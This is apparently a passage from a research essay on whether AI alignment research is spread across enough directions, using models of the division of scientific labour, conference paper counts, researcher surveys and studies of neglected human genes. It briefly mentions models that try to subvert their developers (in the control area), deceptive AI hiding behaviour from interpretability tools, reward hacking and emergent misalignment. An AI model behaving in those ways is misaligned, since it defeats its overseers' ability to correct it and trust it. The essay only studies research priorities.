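Kitcher also argues that ambition can spread researchers out. The forum post *Research Motivations and “The Division of Cognitive Labor”* explains that scientists who want recognition take up neglected but plausible hypotheses more often than scientists who care only about the truth, because pioneers get more credit. The table shows the size of this effect when *p*₁ is 0.6, *p*₂ is 0.2 and *k* is 0.1. It assumes that each person using the successful method is equally likely to get all the credit.

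| People in the field | Best split | Split if people seek credit | Success if all use method I | Success with best split | Success if people seek credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 and 0 | 10 and 0 | 38% | 38% | 38% |
| 20 | 15 and 5 | 20 and 0 | 52% | 54% | 52% |
| 100 | 55 and 45 | 77 and 23 | 60% | 80% | 78% |

In a field of ten researchers, everyone should use the better method. In a field of 20, researchers who seek credit still crowd onto that method, but the field loses very little as a result. In a field of 100, crowding would lose 20 percentage points, but the desire for credit prevents most of that loss.

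If there are many directions, each 10% less promising than the one ranked above it, and *k* is still 0.1, then a field of 100 researchers should work on 14 directions and a field of 400 on 28. The number worth working on grows roughly with the square root of the field's size. So a field's small size can explain why some directions go untried, as the popular argument holds, but in this model the untried directions are the least promising ones.

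Small fields have even more reason to concentrate if a method needs a critical mass. In Kitcher's second version, a few people working on a method achieve little, progress speeds up as more join, and then it levels off. If each method needs 30 people to reach its best chance of success, a field of 30 or fewer should put everyone on the better method, while a field of more than 60 can fully staff both.

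Kitcher assumes that scientists agree about each method's prospects and can recognise a correct answer. The second assumption is doubtful for much of alignment. Someone who pioneers a neglected way of detecting deception may wait years for anyone to establish that it works, while a competent paper in a popular area earns recognition from reviewers immediately. So the desire for credit probably spreads alignment researchers out less than it spreads Kitcher's chemists.

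### Followers and explorers

Researchers rarely know the prospects of every method in advance. *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg and Muldoon, 2009) simulates scientists who learn these prospects as they work. Each point on a landscape stands for an approach, and its height is the significance of what a scientist would learn by using it. Scientists start at random places on the flat ground and know only where they have been or what others have found.

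In the simplest version of the model, scientists are *loners*, who ignore one another. They take a step, continue if the ground rises, and go back and pick a new direction at random if it falls. On level ground they usually stay put, with a 2% chance of moving in a random direction. Weisberg and Muldoon compared loners with *followers*, who prefer approaches that others have already found, and *mavericks*, who avoid them. Groups of followers did worse than groups of loners, and groups of mavericks did far better than either. Mavericks also made followers more productive when both worked in the same field.

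Other philosophers have disputed these results. Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015) argued in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor* that seeking novelty is not necessarily the best strategy, and that errors in the original work led to the opposite conclusion. They also doubted that learning from others helps much when the landscape is complicated. Thoma (2015) objected in *The epistemic division of labor revisited* that implausible modelling choices make it best for everyone in the original model to be a maverick. In Thoma's own model, a mix of explorers and followers can help, because explorers find fruitful areas and followers work through them. *Epistemic Landscapes Reloaded* reproduced the original results in another programming language but found that small changes to the rules the simulated scientists follow could alter the results substantially.

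After these corrections, the models can't show how many mavericks alignment needs. They do support the weaker claim that followers spread only as widely as the people they follow. Adding followers doesn't add starting points, so a field can grow tenfold and explore little more than before. The landscape is also meant to represent a topic about as narrow as a specialised conference, where two approaches can count as different even if only their instruments differ. The models therefore describe how people spread out within interpretability better than how they choose between interpretability and other agendas.

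Scientists' careers suggest that where they start affects what they study later. Zhang, Liu and Xia (2023), in *Scientists' bounded mobility on the epistemic landscape*, mapped 4.4 million computer science papers by the similarity of their titles and abstracts, then traced the paths of 180,339 scientists with at least ten papers each. Most moves between successive papers were short, and long ones were rare. On a 20-by-20 grid of the map, 24% of moves stayed in the same cell, compared with 18% when the order of each scientist's papers was shuffled. Scientists who ranged widely produced more disruptive findings, up to a point, but their work had less impact on average.

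Most alignment researchers joined the field recently, so many still work on topics close to their first ones. If they started in popular areas, the field may stay concentrated there for years, even if nobody still thinks those areas are the best. Researchers in an older field would have had more time to spread out, although they would probably do so slowly because they tend to move between closely related topics.

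### When shared results end a search too early

The philosopher Kevin Zollman has argued that scientists can communicate too much. If early results happen to favour the worse of two theories and everybody hears about them, everybody may abandon the better theory, leaving nobody to discover the mistake (Borg, Frey and colleagues, 2018, *An argumentative agent-based model of scientific inquiry*).

In a simple example, a new method works 60% of the time and the established one works 50% of the time, but researchers don't yet know how good the new one is. Each member of a group tests the new method once, and the group drops it if fewer than half of the tests succeed. A group of five wrongly drops it 32% of the time, and a group of 101 only about 2% of the time. But if 96 of the 101 wait for the first five results and follow them, the large group makes the mistake as often as the small one. If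 five researchers didn't share results and each relied on their own test, all five would give up on the method only 1% of the time.

Few alignment researchers test any one direction, and many read LessWrong, so one discouraging result published there could easily put a large part of the field off the direction it tested.

The evidence that communication does harm is mixed. Borg and colleagues report that Zollman's results disappear under some small changes to the model's settings, though a differently built model has produced similar results. In Borg and colleagues' own model, scientists who meet an objection look for a reply before they consider changing theories. With 10 to 100 scientists, sharing information helped or did no harm, and groups that shared nothing did worst.

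Borg and colleagues counted a run as successful if no rival theory ended up with more people than the best one. Zollman required everyone to converge on the best theory. Neither test measures how many theories still have someone working on them, which matters more for coverage.

### Which groups survive to train students

A field can become uniform even if none of its members changes direction. *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science* (O'Connor, 2019) simulates 100 labs, each equally likely to start out conservative or risk-taking. Conservative projects succeed 80% of the time and earn one unit of credit. Risky projects earn between two and 20 units when they succeed, but success rates vary by lab, and between a quarter and a half of risky labs never succeed. In each round, one of the older labs closes, and a new lab copies the lab with the most credit in a random sample.

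Risky labs did better in this competition than their average returns would suggest. When a risky success earned ten units, they took over as often as conservative labs, although they averaged only 0.5 units per round against 0.8. The best labs, which tend to be risk-takers whose projects succeeded, start most of the new labs. More intense competition strengthened this effect.

Risk-taking spread less easily when students could not repeat their advisers' success. Einstein's student can't expect to discover another relativity, for example, while an economist's student can build another variant of the adviser's model. In the runs that tied at ten units, students of risk-taking labs got new success rates at random. At seven units, conservative labs usually won when these rates were random, but risky labs did better as students became more likely to inherit their adviser's rate.

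Training programmes in alignment may work in a similar way. A fellow with a few months can extend a mentor's method to another model but can't plan on making a discovery as surprising as the mentor's. Directions that divide easily into short projects would then produce more graduates, and later more mentors, than equally good directions that don't. O'Connor's model shows that this is possible but isn't evidence that it has happened.

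Chance also removes variety faster in small fields. If labs closed at random and each was replaced by a copy of a randomly chosen lab, 100 labs split evenly between two types would need about 6,900 replacements, on average, before one type disappeared. Ten labs would need about 65. The early alignment field was small enough to have lost directions by chance, because a single group sometimes pursued an agenda alone. Today's field is less vulnerable because most new safety papers come from people outside its dedicated organisations, and they can bring in directions that insiders never had or have lost.

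### How concentrated alignment papers are

The dataset of safety papers at three machine learning conferences sorts its 2,328 papers from 2019 to 2026 into 17 subject areas.

| Subject area | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 28% |
| Alignment training | 457 | 20% |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | 13% |
| Red-teaming | 286 | 12% |
| Safeguards | 199 | 9% |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | 7% |
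| Six areas with 26 to 55 papers each | 240 | 10% |
| Five areas with two to nine papers each | 27 | 1% |

The four largest areas hold 73% of the papers. Two papers picked at random are about as likely to be in the same area as they would be if the papers were spread evenly over six areas. The five smallest areas include AI welfare, with two papers, and control, with nine. Control research looks for ways to get useful work safely out of a model that may be trying to subvert its developers.

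The most popular research areas have changed as the field has grown. Adversarial robustness, which studies deliberately misleading inputs, was the largest area from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. Testing for dangerous capabilities and for scheming has grown from almost nothing. The field has gained new areas, but most of the work is still in a few large ones.

Conference papers give a distorted picture of some areas. Eight years of proceedings contain nine papers on control, but the 2025 Shallow Review, a yearly catalogue of technical AI safety, lists 22 outputs on control from a single year. According to its *Methodology*, the compilers also searched preprints and forum posts, and sorted what they found into about 70 agendas.

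The catalogue makes the field look much more varied than the conference papers do. Its 74 entries with recent work list 772 outputs in total. The four largest are red-teaming, capability evaluations, reverse engineering of models, and sparse coding, which breaks a model's internal activity into simpler features. Together they have only 22% of the outputs. The catalogue's outputs are as varied as if they were spread evenly over 42 agendas, while the same measure gave six areas for the conference papers.

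Much of this difference comes from the catalogue's finer categories. It divides interpretability into 14 entries, which together account for 26% of its outputs, close to the conference share of 28%. Evaluations and red-teaming make up another 24%. The field therefore looks diverse when papers are grouped by agenda, but concentrated when the same papers are grouped by broad area.

The list's 74 separate lines of recent work are hard to square with AE Studio's complaint that talent and funding concentrate on a handful of agendas, unless those agendas are very broad. But the list shows only that somebody is working on each agenda. A third of the entries have five or fewer outputs for the year, and 74 agendas could still be a small part of an idea space with thousands of directions.

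Output counts may also understate how unevenly people are distributed. The review estimates that "iterative alignment", the everyday work of adjusting a model's behaviour through training, has more than 500 FTEs "in some sense", because most of the large AI companies have teams doing it. That is nearly as many as the 2025 headcount of dedicated technical researchers, but the two entries under that heading list 18 outputs. The review estimates 15 FTEs for AE Studio's neglected approaches.

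The compilers spent only about two hours on each entry. They tried to include early and hard-to-describe work but concede that they mostly captured work people can already write papers about. The result probably leaves out some small directions and makes the field look less varied than it is.

The catalogue also contained errors that its compilers missed in review. A commenter, evidently from AE Studio, found that the three outputs in the company's entry had working links but invented titles. The entry also listed a critique that did not exist, with a placeholder for a link. The compilers had used language models for simple tasks such as extracting details from pages, and said they watched the results closely. The online version now lists a real paper by AE Studio. Invented titles on real links don't change the counts much, but nobody has reported how many other entries had the same problem.

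### Funders, mentors and early agendas

Researchers may cluster on a few agendas partly because a few people decide what gets funded. In the conference dataset, 120 papers credit Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving. Ten credit the Long-Term Future Fund, the next most credited philanthropic funder, and eight credit the Future of Life Institute. Researchers who depend on philanthropic grants therefore have few alternatives if Coefficient Giving dislikes their direction.

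But that funder's preferences can't explain most of the concentration. The 120 papers are only 5% of the total, and only about 600 have a known link to any of the safety organisations, training programmes and funders on the dataset's list. Even if all 600 were in the four largest areas, those areas would still hold at least 64% of the papers without a known link. Machine learning researchers with no known link to the safety community are evidently concentrating on the same areas, perhaps because they already know the methods or because conference reviewers favour work with measurable results.

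Mentors may influence people inside the community more than funders do. MATS, a fellowship programme, led 48 papers in the dataset, slightly more than any company or university. Google DeepMind led 42 but had at least one author on 107, partly because its researchers mentor and co-author work that others lead. OpenAI had at least one author on 74 and Anthropic on 51. Each mentor can guide several newcomers, so a few mentors with similar interests could determine what many newcomers work on first. Testing this would require data on whether fellows' projects are less varied than those of other newcomers, and whether fellows stay with their mentors' directions afterwards.

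Influential papers can also draw researchers to the same few problems. In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* set out five: harmful side effects, reward hacking (scoring well on a measure without doing what its designers wanted), scalable oversight, safe exploration and robustness. According to Roytburg and Miller, several of the field's main approaches grew from that agenda. When a field has few early texts, any one of them can easily shape its direction, which is a reason to expect more clustering in young fields. But a good list of problems should attract people, so its influence alone doesn't show that the field chose badly.

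### What researchers think of the balance

AE Studio's 2024 survey remains the main source on whether researchers consider the field too narrow. The company offered to donate $40 to charity for each eligible response. One participant later wrote that the donation had strongly motivated them to take part and that they doubted they qualified as an alignment researcher. AE Studio told another sceptic that about 80% of the sample had funding for their work.

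Berg and colleagues found that respondents were most enthusiastic about evaluations and interpretability. Ways of adjusting current models came next, then using AI to solve alignment, and theoretical work came last. Respondents also accurately predicted which areas their peers preferred.

The same respondents generally doubted that current agendas cover the plausible approaches well. These answers are compatible because each researcher, like Kitcher's chemists, can sensibly prefer the area that looks best while thinking that too few people work on the others. Berg and colleagues suspect that evaluations and interpretability are popular because they offer quick, measurable and prestigious progress, but the survey had no question about respondents' reasons.

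AE Studio has an interest in this interpretation, because it markets itself as a place for neglected approaches and expects most of its work to fall under the unpopular theoretical heading. It now states on its site that under 10% of alignment researchers expect current methods to succeed before AGI, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. Someone could doubt that current methods will succeed in time and still think that the field has tried every plausible approach.

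In *Expert Survey*, a newer and much more detailed survey of priorities, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of AI reliability and security, and 53 took part. Respondents rated how much each area could reduce the risk of severe harm, and how much progress an extra $10 million over two years would bring. The five highest-ranked areas were research on how abilities emerge as models grow, monitoring of AI agents, and evaluations covering weapons of mass destruction, deception and hacking. Work on interactions between AI systems also ranked highly.

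These priorities don't match the distribution of conference papers. Dangerous-capability evaluations, monitoring and multi-agent safety each have about 2% of the papers. Understanding models' inner reasoning is nearly the largest area at the conferences, but experts placed some of this work among eight areas they considered important yet unlikely to advance much with $10 million.

The mismatch suggests, but doesn't prove, that researchers are in the wrong areas. Companies and institutes often publish evaluations as reports, which the conference data omit. The survey asked about the value of additional money, and an area can deserve all the people it has even if it has little use for more. Most of the top five areas had only three or four raters each, and respondents chose which areas to rate, so they may have favoured their own.

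O'Brien and colleagues warn that without guidance of this kind, newcomers may follow the most visible labs and prevailing approaches and crowd out better but less publicised work. They cite sociological research for this concern but did not test it themselves. However, 52 of their 53 respondents rated at least one area as both important and tractable, so they did not lack ideas.

Two smaller studies show that disagreement about the field is common. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), based on 17 expert interviews, found more opposition to standard views than its author had expected. CaML's *What is the alignment community thinking* polled 14 researchers and a wider group on the Effective Altruism Forum. In the wider group, 84% agreed that deceptive AI systems will be able to hide unwanted behaviour from interpretability tools, while the researchers were more evenly divided. About half of the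 researchers worked mainly on animal welfare, AI sentience or extreme suffering, so they were not a representative sample. Neither study examined whether the field has covered the plausible approaches, and people who disagree about strategy can still work on the same agendas.

### Shared judgement and shared tools

Researchers may concentrate on an area because it is promising. *Emergent misalignment*, which they took up quickly, is a good example. In 2025 researchers found that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as giving harmful advice on a single subject, can make it misbehave much more broadly. The Shallow Review lists 17 outputs on this in the year it covers, as many as for monitoring models' written reasoning and nearly three times as many as for debate, an older agenda in which AI systems argue opposing sides.

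Researchers who crowd into an area after a discovery could be following a fashion or sensibly working through what the discovery opened up. Which description fits better depends on how much each additional paper adds. If each paper adds a tenth of what remains to be found, the 18th adds about 17% as much as the first, and the next researcher would do better on any untried direction at least a sixth as promising. At that rate, a popular area can easily attract too many people even if it is the best one, though nobody has measured how quickly returns fall within an alignment agenda.

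Popularity is weak evidence of quality when people learn what is promising from one another. Respondents to AE Studio's survey may work on interpretability because they think highly of it, or they may think highly of it because they and their colleagues work on it. To distinguish these explanations, someone would have to ask researchers for their opinions before they choose an area, or compare serious attempts inside and outside the popular areas.

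Shared tools are another good reason to concentrate. Sparse coding has 44 outputs in the Shallow Review, and once someone has built the software and trained the components, others can apply them to new questions with little extra work. If a tool cuts the time needed to try a direction from two researcher-years to half a researcher-year, that direction is a better use of time than one without the tool, as long as it is more than a quarter as promising.

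Researchers who choose directions that existing tools support are spending their time well, but they are choosing the directions that are easiest to start rather than the best ones. Some of the directions they pass over may be up to four times as promising. New researchers would make the same choice for the same reason, so the harder directions are likely to wait until somebody does the groundwork.

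## Whether larger and older fields search more widely

If a field's size and age determined how many of its ideas it had explored, large, old fields would have few unexplored ideas left. Citation records and the wording of paper titles offer indirect evidence on whether they do. The best evidence comes from research on human genes, because biologists have a nearly complete list of genes and can check which ones researchers have studied.

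### Citations in large fields

Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, examined 1.8 billion citations among about 90 million papers from 1960 to 2014. They divided the papers into 241 subjects, such as oncology and applied physics, and measured a subject's size by the number of papers it produced in a year. They expected new ideas to struggle to gain attention in large fields, because readers with too much to read rely on papers they already know, and because new ideas that arrive too fast compete with one another before any of them can build a following.

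The table shows what their fitted curves predict for a small field and a very large one.

| Measure | 1,000 papers a year | 100,000 papers a year |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between one year's ranking of the 50 most-cited papers and the next year's | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| Papers classed as disruptive | 49% | 13% |
| Papers among the most disruptive 5% in all subjects | 8.8% | 0.6% |
| Median time for a successful paper to reach the most-cited 0.1% | 9 years | Under 1 year |

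A correlation of 1 would mean the ranking stayed the same from year to year, and 0 would mean one year's ranking was unrelated to the next year's. The most-cited papers also take a larger share of citations as a field grows. When electrical engineering produced about 10,000 papers a year, the top 1% of papers received 8.6% of its citations. At 100,000 papers a year, the top 1% received 16.7%, and the share going to the less-cited half of papers had fallen from 44% to just over 20%.

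Alignment is at the small end of this scale. ICLR and ICML accepted 999 safety papers in 2026, although many more appeared elsewhere.

Large fields are usually also old, so these figures could reflect age. In *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, Chu and Evans tried to separate size from age by comparing each subject with itself over time and controlling for calendar year. A tenfold increase in papers raised the correlation between successive top-50 rankings by 0.09, about as much as 15 years of aging.

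This effect is much weaker than the table suggests. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 papers a year takes two tenfold increases, which together would raise the correlation by 0.18, while the unadjusted difference is 0.49. The rest comes from the passage of time and from lasting differences between subjects. Because a subject gets a year older every calendar year, the 15-year figure combines the effect of age with that of anything else that changed across all of science, such as the arrival of online search.

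Chu and Evans also describe a rival explanation that they can't rule out. A small new field may try various lines of work until it settles on a fruitful one, which lets the field grow. In that case, a stable set of famous papers would suggest that the early search had succeeded. But they doubt that any first set of ideas could guide a field well for many decades.

Their data on individual engineers are harder to explain this way. When the field was ten times as large, a citation by the same author was about two percentage points more likely to go to a paper in the top 0.1%. The size of the field when an author entered it mattered far less than its size at the time of writing. So people who enter a field when it is small don't keep their reading habits as it grows, and we can't count on alignment's few veterans to keep theirs.

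Chance could also account for some of the rise in the correlation. A paper with an expected ten citations a year will typically get between 7 and 13, enough to reorder a list of 50 similar papers. A paper with an expected 1,000 will typically get between about 970 and 1,030. Rankings would therefore be steadier in large fields even if researchers there were just as open to new ideas as those in small fields.

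### What citations can't show

A citation doesn't show what the citing researcher tried. The most-cited article in molecular biology every year from 1982 was a 1976 paper on measuring the amount of protein in a sample. Biologists can use that method, and cite the paper, whatever they are working on. Chu and Evans themselves say it would be hard to call molecular biology stagnant.

Citations also provide little information about failed attempts, which often go unpublished. Citation measures show where attention goes now, while coverage also includes directions tried in the past. A field could narrow its attention every year and still have tried most of its possible directions.

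The figures on disruption have further problems. Chu and Evans call a paper disruptive if later researchers tend to cite it without citing the work it built on. Let *N*ᵢ be the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, *N*ⱼ the number that cite the paper and at least one of its references, and *N*ₖ the number that cite only its references. The disruption index is

*D* = (*N*ᵢ − *N*ⱼ) / (*N*ᵢ + *N*ⱼ + *N*ₖ)

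A paper counts as disruptive if *D* is above zero, which means *N*ᵢ is larger than *N*ⱼ. A long reference list makes this less likely. Suppose anyone who cites a paper has an independent 6% chance of also citing each of its references. If the paper has ten references, 46% of the papers that cite it will also cite at least one of them, so *D* will be slightly above zero. If it has 30 references, 84% will, and *D* will be below zero, even if the paper is just as original.

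Reference lists have grown much longer. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli, 2024) reports that the average article in *Nature* had seven references in 1970 and 51 in 2020. *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (Huang and Xie, 2026) found that, among 47 million papers, the average *D* turns negative at about 11 references. Fields tend to be largest in recent years, so longer reference lists could explain some of the fall from 49% to 13%.

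Defenders of the index dispute how much this matters. *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science* (2026), which challenges Huang and Xie's findings, reports that *D* does not consistently rise or fall with the length of the reference list among papers with the same number of authors. *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025), by Park, Leahey and Funk, shows that disruptiveness has fallen since 1945 even when papers without references are excluded. Funk helped devise the index. The paper also cites studies that found a similar decline without using citations, and others in which disruptiveness rose in young or fast-changing fields, including AI, which would fit the idea that young fields explore more.

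Even if the decline is real, the index is poor at identifying important new work. *Towards a framework for evaluating scientific disruption indices* (Zhou, Zhang and Bi, 2026) tested it on five sets of honoured papers, such as those linked to Nobel Prizes and Turing Awards. On average, the index ranked a random honoured paper above a random other paper 47% of the time, slightly worse than chance. Citation counts did so 95% of the time. Zhou and colleagues caution that a paper can win a prize without being disruptive. Still, the fall in the share of disruptive papers is very weak evidence of how many directions large fields have tried.

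### Counting topics in titles

Titles show more directly what researchers work on. In *Quantifying the Cognitive Extent of Science*, Milojević (2015) used a program to split titles into phrases of up to three words, such as "scanning tunneling microscopy", ignoring general words such as "study", and counted the different phrases among 10,000 phrases from about 3,000 papers. A set of papers with 8,000 different phrases would cover a wider range of topics than a set with 5,000.

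Milojević applied this to 20 million papers in physics, astronomy and biomedicine, some from as early as the 1880s. Over the periods studied, the number of papers published each year grew between a hundredfold and a thousandfold, while the number of different phrases in a sample grew only severalfold.

That contrast exaggerates how slowly the fields broadened, because a sample of 10,000 phrases can't contain more than 10,000 different ones. By the coverage formula, a sample that size would include about 6,300 topics from a field with 10,000 equally popular ones, and about 9,500 from a field with 100,000. A tenfold increase in topics would therefore raise the measure by only about 50%. Milojević found that larger samples behave similarly, so the trends over time are probably sound, but a sample of fixed size can't measure how many topics a whole field covers.

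Papers in these three fields did not become more repetitive as the fields grew. On average, 3,000 recent papers from a field covered more topics than 3,000 papers from when it was smaller. This is evidence against the most pessimistic reading of Chu and Evans, in which growth only adds more papers on the same few subjects.

But more papers didn't reliably bring more variety either. During the Second World War, the number of physics papers fell by a factor of five, but the variety in a sample didn't fall. Physics broadened fastest in the 1970s, when its output had stopped growing. Milojević's later essay for the OECD, *Quantifying the “cognitive extent” of science*, extended the measure to the whole Web of Science, a large database of papers. From 2004 to 2020, the variety of topics grew slowly or not at all, although the number of papers kept rising. Physics, astronomy and biology still broadened,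 while medicine narrowed from about 2009.

The essay also compares countries. China published the most papers in 2019, but equal-sized samples of its papers covered fewer topics than samples from Japan and many western European countries.

Team size may partly explain why variety doesn't increase as science grows, since teams have grown too. In physics and astronomy, a given number of title phrases from single authors and small teams covered as many topics as the same number from the whole field. Phrases from ten-person teams covered 85% as many, and those from physics teams of more than 100 covered only 35%. Large teams didn't add topics that smaller teams had missed.

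A new phrase may be a new name for an old idea, and Milojević's program doesn't merge synonyms. This error could be large in alignment, where researchers often coin terms. Two very different approaches to the same problem can also have nearly identical titles. The field is also barely big enough for the method, since the 2,328 safety papers in the three-conference dataset would not fill one standard sample if their titles are of typical length.

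### Human genes

Unlike alignment researchers, biologists studying human genes don't have to guess how many possibilities there are. Biologists have had a nearly complete list of human genes since 2001, when an advanced draft of the human genome appeared. About 20,000 human genes carry instructions for making proteins. A gene isn't quite a research direction, since related genes often do similar things and researchers can ask many questions about each one.

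*The human genome and drug discovery after a decade* (Isserlin, Bader and colleagues, 2011) looked at whether researchers used the list to branch out. One test covered the 518 human kinases, a family of proteins that drugs often target. The 50 most-studied kinases as of 2002 accounted for 84% of all kinase papers up to then, 77% of those from 2003 to 2008, and 74% in 2009. The 300 least-studied kinases as of 2002 accounted for only 5% in 2009.

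Researchers had written roughly 200,000 papers on kinases, an average of nearly 400 per kinase. If they had chosen kinases at random, even an average of ten papers each would almost certainly have covered every kinase.

Researchers' attention shifted even less in another family, the 48 nuclear hormone receptors, which switch genes on and off in response to hormones and similar molecules. Six of them accounted for 71% of the papers in 1999, and the same six accounted for 72% in 2009.

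Isserlin and colleagues think that research tools explain much of this. Biologists discovered about 30 of the receptors at around the same time in the mid-1990s, when there was little reason to expect some to be more interesting than others. By 2009, nearly all of the 19 most-studied receptors in the family had a good, freely available chemical that acts on them, compared with two of the other 29. Papers on a receptor tended to increase once a chemical for it became available, which suggests that the tools attracted researchers, though toolmakers may also have preferred receptors that were already popular.

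A tool also had to work well and be easy to get. Several of the neglected receptors had chemical tools that worked poorly in cells or that nobody sold.

Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues (2018), in *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*, examined the pattern across the whole genome. They trained a model on 430 physical, chemical and biological properties of genes to predict how many papers each gene had. The predictions had a rank correlation of 0.64 with the real numbers, and 15 of the properties were enough to reach 0.61. Scientists had already suspected that all 15, including the gene's length and the amount of its product in various tissues, affected how easy a gene was to study with older methods.

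Adding the number of papers on similar genes in animals and other organisms raised the correlation to 0.87. Human genes discovered early also continued to be studied more than others. The 16% that researchers had reported on by 1991 accounted for 49% of the literature in 2015.

Popular genes did tend to be more important. The most-studied genes were three to five times as likely to be ones that people can't easily do without, or to turn up in genome-wide searches for genes linked to human traits. But they received about 13 times as much attention as the least-studied genes. That balance could still have been right, since in the models of clustering a field should sometimes put nearly everyone on the better option. A mistake is more likely, though, because attention so closely followed what used to be technically convenient. Stoeger and colleagues could predict a gene's research funding better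 from its basic properties and the history of research on similar genes than from what scientists knew about its role in disease.

### How much of the genome researchers have covered

How much of the genome has been studied depends on what counts as studying a gene. *The characteristics of early-stage research into human genes* (Stoeger and Amaral, 2022) uses the weakest standard, counting a gene as studied if any paper names it in the title or abstract.

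| What counts as studying a gene | Share of genes |
|---|---|
| At least one paper had named it in the title or abstract by 2018 | 86% |
| At least one paper had named it in the title by 2018 | 76% |
| It had been the subject of a full publication by about 2017 | 73% |
| A paper names it in the title or abstract in a given year | 48% |

The third figure comes from Stoeger and colleagues, who found that 27% of genes had never been the subject of a full publication. They estimated that, at the rate of recent decades, researchers would need at least another 50 years to study every gene sufficiently. Studying a gene seriously probably takes more than one paper, so the share of genes that have been seriously studied is likely below 73%.

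These numbers can support either side. A huge field with a complete list of genes has left a quarter or more of them without a proper look, but it has at least named most of them, even though attention stayed concentrated. The 300 neglected kinases show how even a small share of a very large field's output can amount to a lot of work. Researchers published about 120,000 kinase papers in the seven years after 2002, so 5% of a typical year's output would be around 860 papers, or nearly three for each neglected kinase.

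Stoeger and Amaral's data also provide a check on the disruption index. If the index picked up new lines of work, papers that named a gene for the first time should have scored much higher than papers about old genes, but they scored only about three percentile points higher. Papers on genes first named within the previous five years scored about 15 points lower.

### Where neglected genes drop out

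Modern experiments can test thousands of genes at once, so researchers don't have to choose a gene before they start. Richardson, Tejedor Navarro and colleagues (2024), in *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline*, asked why so many genes are still neglected. They considered whether the experiments rarely pick up these genes, whether the scientists who run the experiments pass over them, and whether later researchers fail to follow them up.

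In most kinds of experiment, little-studied genes turned up about as often as any others, but scientists left them out when they wrote up the results. In 148 studies of gene activity, for example, 18,295 genes showed a significant change in at least one experiment, but only 161 appeared in the titles and abstracts. In 15 studies that disabled genes one at a time, 9,268 genes had an effect when disabled, and 18 appeared in the titles and abstracts.

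The small numbers aren't surprising, since an abstract can't list thousands of genes, but the genes scientists chose to name were much better known than the ones they left out. Later papers that cited these studies also mostly named well-known genes. Richardson and colleagues couldn't tell at which stage between the experiment and the finished paper the lesser-known genes dropped out.

Since 2001, papers focused on less-studied genes have tended to receive more citations than papers on popular ones. For large-scale experiments, choosing such genes brought no clear gain or loss in citations. So a citation penalty doesn't explain why scientists avoided less-studied genes, though they may reasonably have expected one.

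An early version of a tool that Richardson and colleagues built to find understudied genes pointed them to *Sfpq*, which nobody had investigated in ageing. Other researchers had shown that cells need it to copy long genes, which suggested that long genes become less active with age. Data from several species supported this. Richardson and colleagues published the finding in December 2022. Two other groups published the same finding within the next three months, so this good direction would not have stayed neglected for long.

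Something similar may happen in alignment. A team that runs a broad set of tests on a model will probably write about the results that fit a familiar topic and leave the odd ones in an appendix. Some published data could therefore already point to untried directions. Nobody has measured how common this is.

### When neglect is deserved

Researchers may have skipped some genes for good reason. *Evolutionary and functional constraints structure human gene research visibility* (Eswaran, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) compared the 500 most-studied genes with a random sample from the less-studied half of the list. The median activity of the less-studied genes was about a quarter as high. These genes were also more often active in only a few tissues, and they tended to be younger in evolutionary terms.

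The most telling difference between the most-studied and less-studied genes is how much they have changed during evolution. When most changes to a protein are harmful, natural selection removes them, and the protein stays similar across related species. Eswaran and colleagues compared human genes with those of the rhesus macaque, using the ratio of changes that alter a protein to changes that don't. A low ratio means that selection has removed most alterations. The median ratio was 0.08 for the most-studied genes and 0.13 for the less-studied ones, so the less-studied genes seem to matter somewhat less, on average, for survival and reproduction.

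Eswaran and colleagues put more weight on practical difficulty. A gene with no close counterpart in mice, or one that is active in only one tissue, is harder to study with standard methods. They still describe the least-studied genes as underexplored. Difficulty is a different reason for neglect from lack of importance, because a better tool can remove only the difficulty. Both ratios are also far below 1, so selection has conserved most genes in both groups. The less-studied sample left out genes with fewer than ten papers, which may differ from both groups.

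Stoeger and Amaral's figures allow a rough estimate of how well researchers picked out the important genes. By 2018, 14% of all genes had never appeared in a paper's title or abstract, compared with only 2.2% of the genes that evolution protects most strongly in humans. A gene missing from all titles and abstracts was therefore about a sixth as likely as an average gene to be in the protected group (2.2/14). Researchers had missed fewer of the important genes than they would have by choosing at random. This supports the objection that untried options are worse than tried ones, at least when researchers can judge importance in advance.

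It is easier to judge the importance of an unstudied gene than of an untried alignment direction. Geneticists can see signs of a gene's importance in the DNA of people and other species before anyone studies the gene closely. Untried alignment methods have no comparable record, so alignment researchers have probably skipped good and bad directions at more similar rates than geneticists have skipped important and unimportant genes.

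Importance doesn't explain all of the neglect of genes, either. Richardson and colleagues mention a US National Institutes of Health list of promising targets for Alzheimer's disease. Of the genes on it, 44% had never appeared in the title or abstract of a paper on the disease.

### What growth would do to the gaps

Gene research is a large, well-funded field with a complete list of what there is to study, yet researchers have barely examined much of it. This supports the crowding reply that a small field's gaps may not be due to its size, and that growth alone may not close them.

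Growth helps more when more of the additional tries go to neglected directions. In the earlier example of 1,000 directions, 100 popular ones received 90% of 1,600 tries, and coverage was 25%. The table shows what happens if the number of tries grows tenfold, to 16,000.

| Share of all tries that go to the 900 neglected directions | Coverage after tenfold growth |
|---|---|
| Stays at 10% | 85% |
| Falls to 5% | 63% |
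| Falls to 1% | 25% |

Growth increases coverage unless the neglected directions get no additional tries. Even if their share of tries halves, coverage more than doubles. Real fields seem to be somewhere between these cases. The share of kinase papers on kinases outside the top 50 rose from 16% before 2003 to 26% in 2009, while the top six nuclear hormone receptors kept their share of papers in that field for a decade.

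Small size and youth are therefore still some evidence of low coverage, but large size is less reliable evidence of high coverage. If alignment grew to 20,000 researchers, that alone would not show that the field had tried most of the directions worth trying.

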